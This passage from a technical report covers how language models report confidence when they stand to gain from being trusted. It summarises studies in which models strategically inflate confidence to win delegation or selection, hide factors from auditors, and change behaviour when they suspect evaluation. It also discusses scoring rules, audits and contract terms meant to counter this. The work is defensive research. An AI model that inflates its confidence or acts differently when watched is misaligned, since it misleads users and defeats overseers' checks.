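Suppose a simplified single round has 100 tasks, half of them easy, and that half of the agents are honest and the other half strategic. If every agent reports honestly, the user delegates the 50 easy tasks and gains 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. If the strategic agents instead inflate their reports on 56% of their 25 hard tasks, the user also delegates 14 hard tasks. The user loses 0.45 on each of these compared with doing it alone, for a total loss of 6.3, about half of the gain.

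Knowing about the bluffs doesn't help this user, who knows that about 14 of the 64 tasks with high reports are hard but can't tell which. The 64 tasks still have a 70% chance of success on average, so delegating all of them remains the best policy. Refusing them all would lose the whole 12.5.

Skepticism helps when bluffs are so common that never delegating is better than trusting the agents. If all agents were strategic and of low ability, a trusting user would lose 562% of the value an honest agent could have added. A user who knew the agents were like this could limit the loss to 100% by never delegating.

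The 68% depends heavily on an assumption. The model played only the first round, and Arghal and colleagues assumed that strategic agents would inflate every report in the second round. About two-thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from that second round.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the game. The researchers assigned the incentive, and the prompt called the model strategic. The model may partly have been acting out that label, since it inflated its reports on 47% of hard tasks even when its reputation was so poor that, in equilibrium, no report would affect its pay. The user in the game is a formula that updates beliefs perfectly and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent, and the theory covers only two rounds. The experiments tested one model, and they show that a model can follow an incentive to inflate, but not how often ordinary training creates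 one.

### Which guarantees survive misreporting

How misreporting affects a guarantee depends on whether the model misreports the same way during calibration and in use. Suppose first that it does, and that the insurer in the hypothetical claims case fits a new calibration map to the false reports.

| Reports | Lowest monthly bill | Claims accepted with a 5% error budget |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 21,000 | 8,720 |
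| Every report raised by the same increasing map | 21,000 | 8,720 |
| 56% of the claims at 0.70 reported at 0.99 | 32,200 | None |
| 1.0 for every claim | 41,000 | None |

Distorting every confidence by the same increasing function does no lasting harm, because it keeps the claims in order. If 0.70, 0.92 and 0.99 become 0.95, 0.98 and 0.999, all three pass the insurer's old threshold of 0.9, and the insurer only has to choose a new one to fix this.

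When the model reports 1.0 for every claim, the map turns each report into 0.918, the model's overall accuracy, so the insurer can only accept all the claims or none. Suppose the model instead inflates only some of the doubtful claims, reporting 0.99 for 1,120 claims that belong at 0.70. The error rate at the 0.99 level then rises from 1% to 5.6%, and no map based on the report alone can separate those claims from the rest.

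Certificates and conformal thresholds remain valid in all of these cases, because the model misreports in the same way on the labelled claims and the new ones. The misreporting usually causes the policy to accept fewer claims, or to make more mistakes while staying within its limit.

The guarantee fails if the model inflates only in use. Suppose the insurer's test accepts 500 claims and finds 4% errors, which gives an upper limit of about 5.8% at $\delta = 0.05$ (here the failure probability). In use, a similar 500 claims pass the threshold, along with 200 that the model has inflated, 60% of them wrong. The error rate is now

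$$\frac{500 \times 0.04 + 200 \times 0.60}{700} = \frac{140}{700} = 20\%.$$

As with other kinds of distribution shift, the upper limit is still correct for the test conditions but not for the claims in use.

This can happen even if the model never suspects it is being tested. An owner who measured gpt-oss-120b with the plain mathematics prompt would have found a 13.2% error rate among answers with a reported confidence of 0.90 or more. In a system whose prompt mentioned the fee and the user's trust, as the game's prompt did, the rate would have been 26%. The labelled cases therefore must use the same prompt and incentives as the real ones.

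Some of the methods for distribution shift also work against strategic misreporting. The bound for an adaptive threshold holds for any sequence of reports, including one the model chooses to defeat the threshold, as long as someone checks every accepted case. A random audit measures the true error rate among accepted claims if the model can't predict which claims the auditors will pick.

### When calibration cases look like tests

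A model may be able to recognize calibration cases. An insurer's labelled claims, for example, may have old dates or lack the customer messages that accompany live ones. If the model reports its confidence more carefully when it suspects a test, the owner will certify a threshold based on reports that are more careful than those the model gives in use.

Evidence from late 2026 makes this a realistic concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

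Anthropic looked for internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating its behavioral audits as tests. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

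Other studies have measured the change directly, with different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Telling the previous version the same thing made almost no difference (57% and 53%). These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

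OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six models tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model what the evaluation was measuring made a significant difference, but telling it that it was being evaluated did not. When the stated purpose was false, results moved the opposite way.

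These studies measured actions and did not test whether confidence reports change, but they still give owners a reason to doubt that labelled and live cases are exchangeable. If the model is less reliable in tests than in use, the threshold will be too strict and the insurer will pay for unnecessary reviews. If it is more reliable in tests, accepted errors can exceed the limit without anyone noticing.

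### How far this is a calibration problem

Arghal and colleagues argue that confidence reporting under delegation is a strategic problem rather than a calibration one. Their strongest evidence is the first experiment, in which the model had the exact figures for its chances and still misreported them, so better estimates wouldn't have made its reports more honest.

Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) also treat confidence as part of a game in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, but they concentrate on the user. In their framework, people learn when to accept an answer and when to verify it from the confidence display and the feedback that follows. They tested this in a pilot study with 180 participants. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, giving people feedback on every item and scoring their decisions roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong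 recommendations. The AI reported confidence in the same way throughout, so the pilot is evidence about careless reliance and can't show whether the same feedback would restrain a model that adapts its reports.

The results of Asad and colleagues seem more encouraging, because their models often reported low belief in answers they were prepared to defend. But those reports had no consequences for the models. If an overseer began accepting answers based on reported belief, a model that gained from acceptance would have a reason to inflate its reported belief too, especially if it were competing with other models for the work.

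Calibration methods can measure a stable distortion. But if a model's reports change with what it stands to gain, the measurement goes out of date, so the owner has to change the incentive.

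## Making truthful reports pay

The usual way to reward honest reports is a proper score, such as the Brier penalty that RLCR uses in training. As shown earlier for RLCR, a model that estimates its answer has a chance $p$ of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting $p$, and exaggerating by $d$ lowers that reward by $d^2$.

### How a threshold breaks the score

This result assumes that the model has no other stake in its report. Now suppose that having an answer accepted is worth $b$ to the model, and that the score has a weight of $\eta$. If the model has to exaggerate by $d$ to reach the threshold, it gains $b$ and loses $\eta d^2$, so exaggerating pays whenever

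$$b > \eta d^2.$$

The model gets the full benefit as soon as its report reaches the threshold, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, the model gains from any exaggeration of less than 0.1 that reaches the threshold. In the constructed claims case, where the threshold is 0.9, the model would report 0.9 for every draft it believes has a chance between 0.8 and 0.9. The worst of these drafts costs the insurer 10 on average to accept and 5 to review, so the lie costs the insurer at most 5 per claim. Quadrupling the weight of the score would halve the range in which lying benefits the model, but no finite weight would eliminate it.

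If the insurer knew $b$, it could raise the threshold to 1.0. Exaggerating would then be worthwhile only for drafts with a chance above 0.9, the ones the insurer wants to accept. But every accepted draft would carry a report of 1.0, so auditors couldn't use the reports to decide which drafts to check.

### Inflation under competition for selection

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the threshold condition and tests how language models behave when they compete. In one test, six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models each offered material for a web search, and a coordinator selected the two with the highest confidence. The researchers kept each agent's material and original confidence fixed, then asked each agent for a final confidence under different rewards.

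Across 200 searches, rewarding agents for being selected raised their reports by an average of 0.218 compared with simply asking again. Of the agents that started below the cut-off, 95.8% moved above it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of those agents still moved above the cut-off.

The score was a weak deterrent to exaggeration in this test. Being selected was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so exaggerating by any amount less than 1 to get selected raised an agent's expected payoff. A perfectly strategic agent would have crossed whenever it could, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why nearly half of the agents did not cross. Some may not have worked out the payoffs. When a tool calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% of agents crossed under the Brier score.

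Inflated reports also lead to worse selections. Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation in which six specialist agents competed for two places to diagnose database faults, and software chose the report that gave each agent the highest payoff. The selected pair met the benchmark's success criterion in 62.7% of cases with an ordinary Brier score, compared with 90.7% with honest reports.

### Compensated scoring

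Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier's solution is to subtract that gain from the forecaster's pay whenever the mayor does so:

$$\text{payment} = \eta \times \text{proper score} - \text{benefit from the decision}.$$

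The benefit and the subtraction cancel, leaving the forecaster with only the proper score. Boutilier proves that any payment rule making honesty optimal must subtract the benefit this way.

The overseer must therefore know what the benefit is worth. If the overseer provides the benefit, for example as points for acceptance in a training reward, subtracting it is the same as not giving it. Compensation is more useful when the benefit exists for another reason, such as a fee per accepted draft that the vendor's contract already sets.

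A small error in estimating the benefit does limited harm. If the insurer in the constructed case knows the benefit to within 0.001, and the score has a weight of 1, the model gains from exaggerating only if it exaggerates by no more than $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$. The insurer then loses at most about 1.6 per claim. Boutilier also suggests making the penalty steepest near the threshold, since a false report that doesn't change the decision does the decision-maker no harm.

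### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou and colleagues extend compensated scoring so that an agent also bears the cost of displacing a better one. Their payment to each agent is

$$-G - C + \frac{z}{\varepsilon}\big[x\,y + \eta S\big].$$

- $G$ is the benefit the agent gets from being selected, which the payment cancels.
- $x$ is the value of the agent's place (zero if it isn't selected), and $y$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so $x\,y$ gives the agent credit for a right answer.
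- $C$ is the pivot charge, the reported value that the other agents lose because this one took a place.
- $S$ is the proper score, with weight $\eta$.
- $z$ is 1 if the overseer audits the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an audit. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ keeps the average payment the same as if the overseer audited everything.

Suppose two agents compete for one place worth 1. The first believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being right, and the second reports 0.65. If the first reports 0.66, it wins the place, but it expects a credit of only 0.60 and pays a pivot charge of 0.65. It also expects to lose $0.06^2 = 0.0036$ on the proper score. The lie lowers its expected payoff by 0.0536, about 15 times as much as under compensated scoring, where only the 0.0036 applies.

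The difference matters most when the overseer has misjudged the benefit. If 0.01 of benefit remains uncompensated, an agent under compensated scoring gains by overtaking a rival whose report is up to 0.1 higher. Under pivot scoring, the agent gains only if the rival's report is no more than about 0.01 higher.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on the web searches, with the tool showing agents the expected payoff of each report.

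| Payment | Average distance from original confidence | Agents crossing the cut-off | Searches with the same selection as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the inflation, and the simpler one reproduced the honest selection more often. Pivot scoring did better in simulations with errors. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs that agents calculated, pivot scoring produced the wrong selection in 11.2% of cases and compensated scoring in 18.6%. When the overseer misjudged the benefit by 5%, pivot scoring kept the honest selection in 46.5% of cases and compensated scoring in about 15%. Neither of these last two rates is high enough for an overseer who can only guess at what the agents gain. The language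 models were also given the payoff table, so the experiment doesn't show that they would respond to either method without it.

Sparse audits make the payments erratic. At a 10% audit rate, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full audits for the web searches and 30 times as high for the database faults. The overseer audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payment in the current round, so it doesn't cover agents that care about their reputation, as in the Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues, or agents that collude or change their answers to suit the rule.

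The pivot idea also works for a single model facing a threshold. The insurer in the constructed case could give the model 1 point for each accepted draft that is right and subtract 0.9 points for every accepted draft. An accepted draft then scores $p - 0.9$ on average, which is positive only when the insurer wants to accept. This is the insurer's own cost rule divided by 50. More generally, *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains that the payoff of someone who acts on a forecast is a proper score. Any report on the correct side of 0.9 gets the same score, so the insurer should add a small Brier score to give the model a reason to report its exact probability.

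### Audits that the report can't avoid

A model can also exploit the rule that decides which cases get scored. In the constructed claims case, reviewers check every deferred draft, but auditors check only 7.5% of accepted ones. Suppose the model receives a Brier penalty for each checked draft. If a draft has a 0.89 chance of being right, an honest report sends it to review, with an expected penalty of 0.098. Reporting 0.90 gets the draft accepted and lowers the expected penalty to 0.007. The model therefore gains by exaggerating, even if acceptance brings no other benefit. Multiplying the penalty on each audited draft by $1/0.075 \approx 13$ removes this incentive.

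Audits can also encourage under-reporting. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reports of how much each factor in the input influenced a model's answer. An auditor tests such a report by changing one factor at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. If the auditor mostly tests the factors the model calls important, the model can avoid penalties from noisy tests by calling factors unimportant. Under this rule, a simulated agent that maximized its score hid 36.9% of the factors. It reported every factor truthfully when the audits didn't depend on its report. Reserving just 10% of the auditing for such audits brought truthful reporting to about 98%.

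That 10% won't always be enough, because the theorem behind it compares honesty only with hiding every factor. One example has four factors with influences of 1, 1/3, 0 and 0, a budget of two audits, and three tests per audit, as in the study. Hiding only the factor with an influence of 1/3 gives an expected penalty of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 for honesty. The reserved share would have to exceed 40% for honesty to have the lower expected penalty. Weighting each result by the inverse of its audit chance, as Zhou and colleagues do, solves the problem without a larger share, provided every factor has some chance of an audit.

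In some systems nobody learns whether an answer the overseer rejected was right, so a false report about it carries no penalty. Audits must therefore include rejected answers. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a related 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues. In a market whose forecasts determine a decision, honesty is strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Checking a random sample of rejected answers serves the same purpose and usually takes fewer resources than acting on them.

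### How a forecaster games calibration error

An overseer might instead reward a low expected calibration error (ECE), since the contract promises calibration, but a forecaster can often lower its ECE by lying. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if honest reporting at least approximately minimizes the expected error. They found that the standard calibration measures were far from truthful when forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

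An example with 300 answers in three blocks, adapted from theirs, shows how the lie works. The forecaster knows the true chances in advance.

| Answers | Chance of being right | Number right | Honest report | Strategic report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.5 | 56 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Next 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 for 12 answers, 0 for 88 |
| Last 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

By chance, 56 of the 100 answers the honest forecaster reported at 0.5 were right instead of 50, so its ECE is $\frac{100}{300} \times 0.06 = 0.02$. The strategic forecaster sees the same 56 right answers and then reports 0.5 for 12 answers it knows are wrong. Now 56 of 112 answers at 0.5 are right, and its ECE is exactly 0. If fewer than 50 had been right, it could have made up the difference by reporting 0.5 for answers from the last block. However, the strategic forecaster's Brier score is worse, at 0.093 compared with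 0.083 for the honest forecaster.

A reporter that never sees outcomes can still game ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. Each bin adds random error, so honest reports spread over ten equally full bins produce roughly three times as much error as reports in a single bin. A model trained to minimize ECE would therefore tend to become like the flat model in the ten-answer example, which is perfectly calibrated but whose confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

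### What is impossible in sequence

A useful calibration measure should be complete, meaning its value approaches zero for calibrated reports as cases accumulate, and sound, meaning it stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25 no matter how many flips it forecasts.

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful when forecasts come one after another, even if the outcomes are independent. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of ten fair coins will land heads, then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. In one run out of 1,024, all ten coins land tails. Honest reports look badly miscalibrated in that run, because the forecaster said 0.5 ten times and never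 saw heads. If it also says 0.5 for the ten certain events, its record looks perfect, because half of the twenty events happened. A forecaster that lies in this run and is honest in all others therefore has a lower expected error than one that is always honest. This example assumes that the order of the cases doesn't affect the measure. The full proof removes that assumption by changing a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one a case at a time and finding a step at which lying lowers the expected error.

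The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem, because the lie in the proof helps the forecaster only in very rare runs. Gokul and colleagues construct complete and sound measures that come very close to truthfulness. They subtract an allowance for random error, so that an honest forecaster with ordinary bad luck has nothing to repair by lying, and then add a small Brier penalty. The largest proportion of the expected error that lying can remove shrinks almost exponentially as the number of cases grows.

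Haghtalab and colleagues had earlier proposed measuring calibration error on a random subset of the cases. The forecaster can't predict which of its past errors will count, so it can't reliably cancel them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

### An exactly truthful measure for batches

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the model submits all its reports before it learns any outcomes. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) pick a random cut point between 0 and 1 and split the reports into those below it and those at or above it. On each side, they sum the differences between report and outcome. They then add the squares of the two sums and divide by the square of the number of cases. The measure is the average result over all cut points.

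Its expected value combines the squared bias of the reports, which is zero for honest ones, with a term that comes from the randomness of the outcomes. That second term is the same wherever the reports fall, so the model gains nothing by crowding its reports together.

But crowding may not be penalized either. In the ten-answer example, suppose the true chances are 0.9 for five answers and 0.7 for the other five. Honest reports and a flat 0.8 both have an expected error of 0.015. Honesty is better than every other policy if the model must choose its reporting rule before it knows which cases will be in the batch. This is normally the case when a model handles each claim in a separate conversation, but an overseer should still use a Brier score to reward informative reports.

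*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that chooses its own answers can also cheat by switching to an answer whose correctness is easier to predict. An answer with a 50% chance of being right adds more random error than one with a 10% chance, so the worse answer can produce a lower calibration error. The paper's correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of cases, to the measure. This makes the answer most likely to be right the best choice again, much as the bonus for correctness does in RLCR.

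### Truthfulness and guarantees for decisions

An overseer also wants a low calibration error to guarantee that acting on the reports is safe. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that this aim conflicts with truthfulness in sequential forecasting. If a complete measure limits the loss of everyone who acts on the forecasts, then in some situations an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to the number of cases $T$, while a strategic forecaster's grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. People's actions change abruptly at their thresholds, so a measure that protects them all must also change abruptly, and a small lie can then greatly reduce the measured error.

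The conflict largely disappears if the true chances contain a little random variation, so that they don't pile up at a single value. Qiao and Zhao's measure is the largest total bias among reports below any cut-off, computed on a random subset of cases. It protects every decision-maker and is nearly truthful under this assumption. The constructed claims model violates the assumption because it has only three levels of confidence. For independent outcomes, however, the measure is truthful to within a constant factor even without the variation.

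An overseer with one known decision to make can avoid the conflict by scoring the model on the overseer's own costs, as the insurer does by charging 0.9 per accepted draft. The impossibility result applies to a measure that must work for everyone.

### Choosing a practical measure

| Measure | What it assumes | Must the model care about its score in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score in training | Nothing else in training rewards acceptance, and honest habits last | No |
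| Compensated or pivot payments | The overseer knows what the model gains | Yes |
| Hidden threshold with a proper score | The model can't learn the threshold from past decisions | Yes |
| Random audits, including rejected cases | The model can't predict them, and the auditors are accurate | Yes as a deterrent, no as a measurement |
| Second signal | The signal predicts errors, and the model can't control it | No |

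Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, whether or not the model later pursues a high score. But a later prompt could give the model a different incentive. Zhou and colleagues changed models' reports considerably just by describing a reward for selection.

Hiding the threshold is useless without a score, since a report of 1.0 passes any threshold. Boutilier argues that with a score, secrecy reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model's estimate of the threshold is uniform from 0.8 to 1.0, and that $b = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$. Exaggerating by $d$ raises the chance of acceptance by $5d$, so the model gains $0.05d - d^2$, which is greatest at $d = 0.025$. With a known threshold, the largest profitable lie was 0.1, but with a hidden one the model exaggerates on nearly every case in the range. It can also narrow down the threshold by observing which reports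 pass. The overseer could prevent this by choosing a new random threshold for each case, but it would then sometimes accept drafts it should review, or vice versa.

Payments and penalties depend most on the model's motives. Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models, which nearly always chose the best-paying report when shown a table of expected payoffs. When told only the audit rule, the models chose the truthful report much less often, even where it paid best. An overseer that relies on payments should therefore state the payoffs in the prompt and test whether reports change as expected. A model that doesn't respond to the payoffs may still inflate its reports for some other reason.

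Audits still measure the error rate of such a model. A second signal, such as a probe, token probabilities or a separate assessor, can also help the overseer find individual cases where the stated confidence is too high. This works only while the model's reward doesn't depend on the signal. If the overseer rewards the model for a high probe reading, training may change the activations that the probe reads without making the answers more accurate.

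## Writing the contract and testing whether it is met

In the constructed claims case, where the confidence threshold is 0.9, a full contract needs other terms besides an error limit. All the terms below are invented.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Event | A draft is correct if a senior claims handler, who hasn't seen the draft or its confidence, makes the same decision and sets a payment within 2% of the draft's. |
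| Unit | One whole claim, including every value the model takes from its documents. |
| Population | Vehicle claims of up to 2,000, in English, under the policy wording of October 2026. |
| Excluded cases | Suspected fraud, larger claims and any type of claim missing from the test data. These always go to a reviewer and don't count towards the 10,000 claims a month. |
| System | One dated model version, with a fixed prompt, confidence question, temperature and quantization, and the software that reads the confidence. |
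| Guarantee | At most 5% of accepted drafts are wrong ($\alpha = 0.05$). A system that breaks this limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test ($\delta = 0.05$). |
| Group term | At most 8% of accepted drafts for injury claims are wrong, with the same $\delta$. |
| Evidence | 1,250 random claims from September and October 2026, one per customer, plus extra injury claims. The insurer runs them with the live prompt and uses none of them to choose the threshold. |
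| Review | Reviewers get at least 91% of deferred claims right and have time for 2,000 reviews and 600 audits a month. If a backlog builds up, claims wait and the threshold stays at 0.9. |
| Audit | Each month, auditors decide 600 random accepted claims without seeing the drafts. Finding 24 errors triggers an alarm. |
| Incentives | The vendor earns the same fee whether or not the insurer accepts a draft, and discloses any training that rewarded the model for acceptance. The prompt doesn't mention fees or audits. |
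| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or immediately if any part of the system changes. |
| Breach | After an alarm, the head of claims orders a second audit of 600 claims within ten working days. If it also finds 24 errors, or if audit results stop arriving, automatic acceptance stops until a new test passes. |

The alarm limit is 24 errors, not the 19 in the earlier audit example, because this model's expected error rate is 2.75% instead of 2%. At that rate, each audit has just under a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Stopping acceptance after a single alarm would cause a needless shutdown in more than 40% of years. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 2.5%, but makes a real increase in errors harder to detect. If the error rate rises to 5%, a single audit raises an alarm 89% of the time, while two audits in a row both do so only 79% of the time.

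### The acceptance test

Suppose the vendor offers two versions of the model, and the insurer uses the cost-based threshold of 0.9 for both. On the 1,250 test claims, version A is wrong on 9 of 750 drafts at 0.99 confidence, 19 of 250 at 0.92 and 82 of 250 at 0.70. Version B reports only two confidence levels and is wrong on 55 of 875 drafts at 0.94 and 47 of 375 at 0.87.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
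|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts overall | 110 (8.8%) | 102 (8.2%) |
| Abstention floor for a 5% limit | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| ECE | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Drafts accepted | 1,000 (80%) | 875 (70%) |
| Wrong among accepted | 28 (2.8%) | 55 (6.3%) |
| Clopper-Pearson upper limit | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Result for the 5% limit | Pass | Refuse |

The insurer must refuse version B even though it makes fewer errors overall and has less than half of version A's ECE. About 94% of the drafts it reports at 0.94 are right, so its confidence is accurate, but a group with 6% errors can't meet a 5% limit. The only other threshold accepts everything, and recalibration can't change which drafts share a confidence level. The low abstention floor shows that version B is accurate enough that it could meet the limit if its confidence separated right drafts from wrong ones well.

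Version A also has to pass the injury test. The insurer labels extra injury claims until it has 300 that the policy would accept, and finds 12 errors. The upper confidence limit is 6.4%, so version A passes. The insurer doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because version A must pass both tests. If the true error rate exceeds either test's limit, version A has at most a 5% chance of passing that test.

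The next table gives the expected monthly results, calculated from long-run error rates instead of the sample. Version A has the error rates of the original claims case, and version B makes 420 errors in 7,000 accepted drafts. Each review or audit takes 12 minutes and costs 5, and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Reviews and audits | Reviewer hours | Wrong decisions | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
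| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 820 | 41,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Version A under the contract | 2,600 | 520 | 204 | 23,200 |
| Version B at the same threshold | 3,600 | 720 | 384 | 37,200 |

If reviewers got 5% of deferred claims wrong, version A's bill would rise by 5,000, while reviewing everything would cost 25,000 more.

Version B would still be cheaper than either accepting or reviewing everything. If version A didn't exist, refusing version B would leave the insurer reviewing every claim, which would cost an extra 12,800 a month. An insurer that finds this too expensive should raise its error limit before the test, because the limit no longer constrains anything if the insurer raises it after seeing the results.

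### Choosing the cheapest policy that meets a target

The 5% limit covers only accepted drafts, but a customer whose claim goes to a reviewer can also get a wrong decision. *READY or Not*, which the company Scale AI published in September 2026, sets a target for the whole system and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it. With acceptance rate $A$, selective risk $R$ and a share $a_h$ of deferred cases that reviewers get right,

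$$\text{reliability} = A(1-R) + (1-A)\,a_h.$$

The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to find the confidence threshold that required the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A policy qualified if the 95% lower limit on its reliability reached the target.

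No clinician reviewed the deferred cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. The table shows four of the systems at a target of 76%. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the policy would still qualify.

| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Lower limit on reliability | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
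| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | None is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems but failed because its policy sent so few cases to people that even perfect reviewers would have raised the lower limit only to 73.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, and none gave a usable threshold, so every case went to review.

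Across all systems and 31 targets, the five-point margin raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95%. This is good evidence for aiming above the target when choosing a threshold. However, some qualifying policies, like Gemini's, automate nothing, so an owner should check the share of cases sent to review as well as whether the policy qualified.

Comparing models at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the cases used to choose thresholds, and Qwen's confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's verdicts needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's next available threshold overshot the target by a wide margin.

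The weakest part of the study is its assumption that reviewers have a constant accuracy of 90%. This may be optimistic, because Xu and colleagues found that deferred cases are often hard for people too. At 80% accuracy, the average share of cases sent to review rises from 53% to 76%. The definition of success matters almost as much. Counting correct verdicts reached by a seriously flawed process as failures raised the average share to 70%.

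The insurer can use the same formula to set its review clause. Suppose it wants at least 95% of all decisions to be right. Version A accepts 80% of claims, and at worst 3.8% of those are wrong, so reviewers have to get a little over 90% of the deferred claims right. The insurer rounds this up to 91% in the contract. To check whether reviewers meet this target, a second handler has to decide a sample of deferred claims independently.

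Some changes to the contract don't require running the system again. According to *READY or Not*, the owner can reuse saved results if only the target or the costs change, and can sometimes rescore the saved outputs if the definition of a correct answer changes.

### What UK and EU documents ask about confidence and review

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analyses 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services, including laws, guidance and official templates. Both the UK and EU documents call for testing and human oversight, but they leave most of the measures and pass marks to the organizations involved. In one UK testing framework's example, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Other UK guidance recommends running the same prompt several times and sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers.

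The instruction to send uncertain outputs to a reviewer is vague, as Yorke's experiment shows. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as the examples in the prompt. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 sent 36.0% of outputs to review under the default configuration and only 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step first. Accuracy among unflagged outputs was 83.6% in the first case and 68.7% in the second, barely higher than with no review.

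Part of this gap may have arisen because, when the model reasoned first, the software read a token probability from before the final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. This possible error is also why the system clause has to cover the software that reads the confidence as well as the model. The UK template for public transparency records would make such a clause hard to check, because it lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf tools.

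The exclusion clause matters for a similar reason. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. A vendor could use the same filter to report higher accuracy for the same model.

The documents are weakest on what happens after a failed check. Yorke found that UK documents seldom specify this, and that their advice on pausing or stopping a tool is not binding. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires organizations to suspend a high-risk system in some circumstances. Yorke proposes a short assurance record that shares much of its content with the contract, including the tested version, the exclusions, the review rule and the triggers for action. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record improves decisions.

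### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its main duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Under the human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A confidence display that increases over-reliance, like the one Jain and colleagues tested, would fit badly with that aim.

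The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't mention calibration or selective risk. The vendor in the claims case could declare an overall accuracy of 91.8% for either version, and the insurer would not learn how many accepted drafts are wrong.

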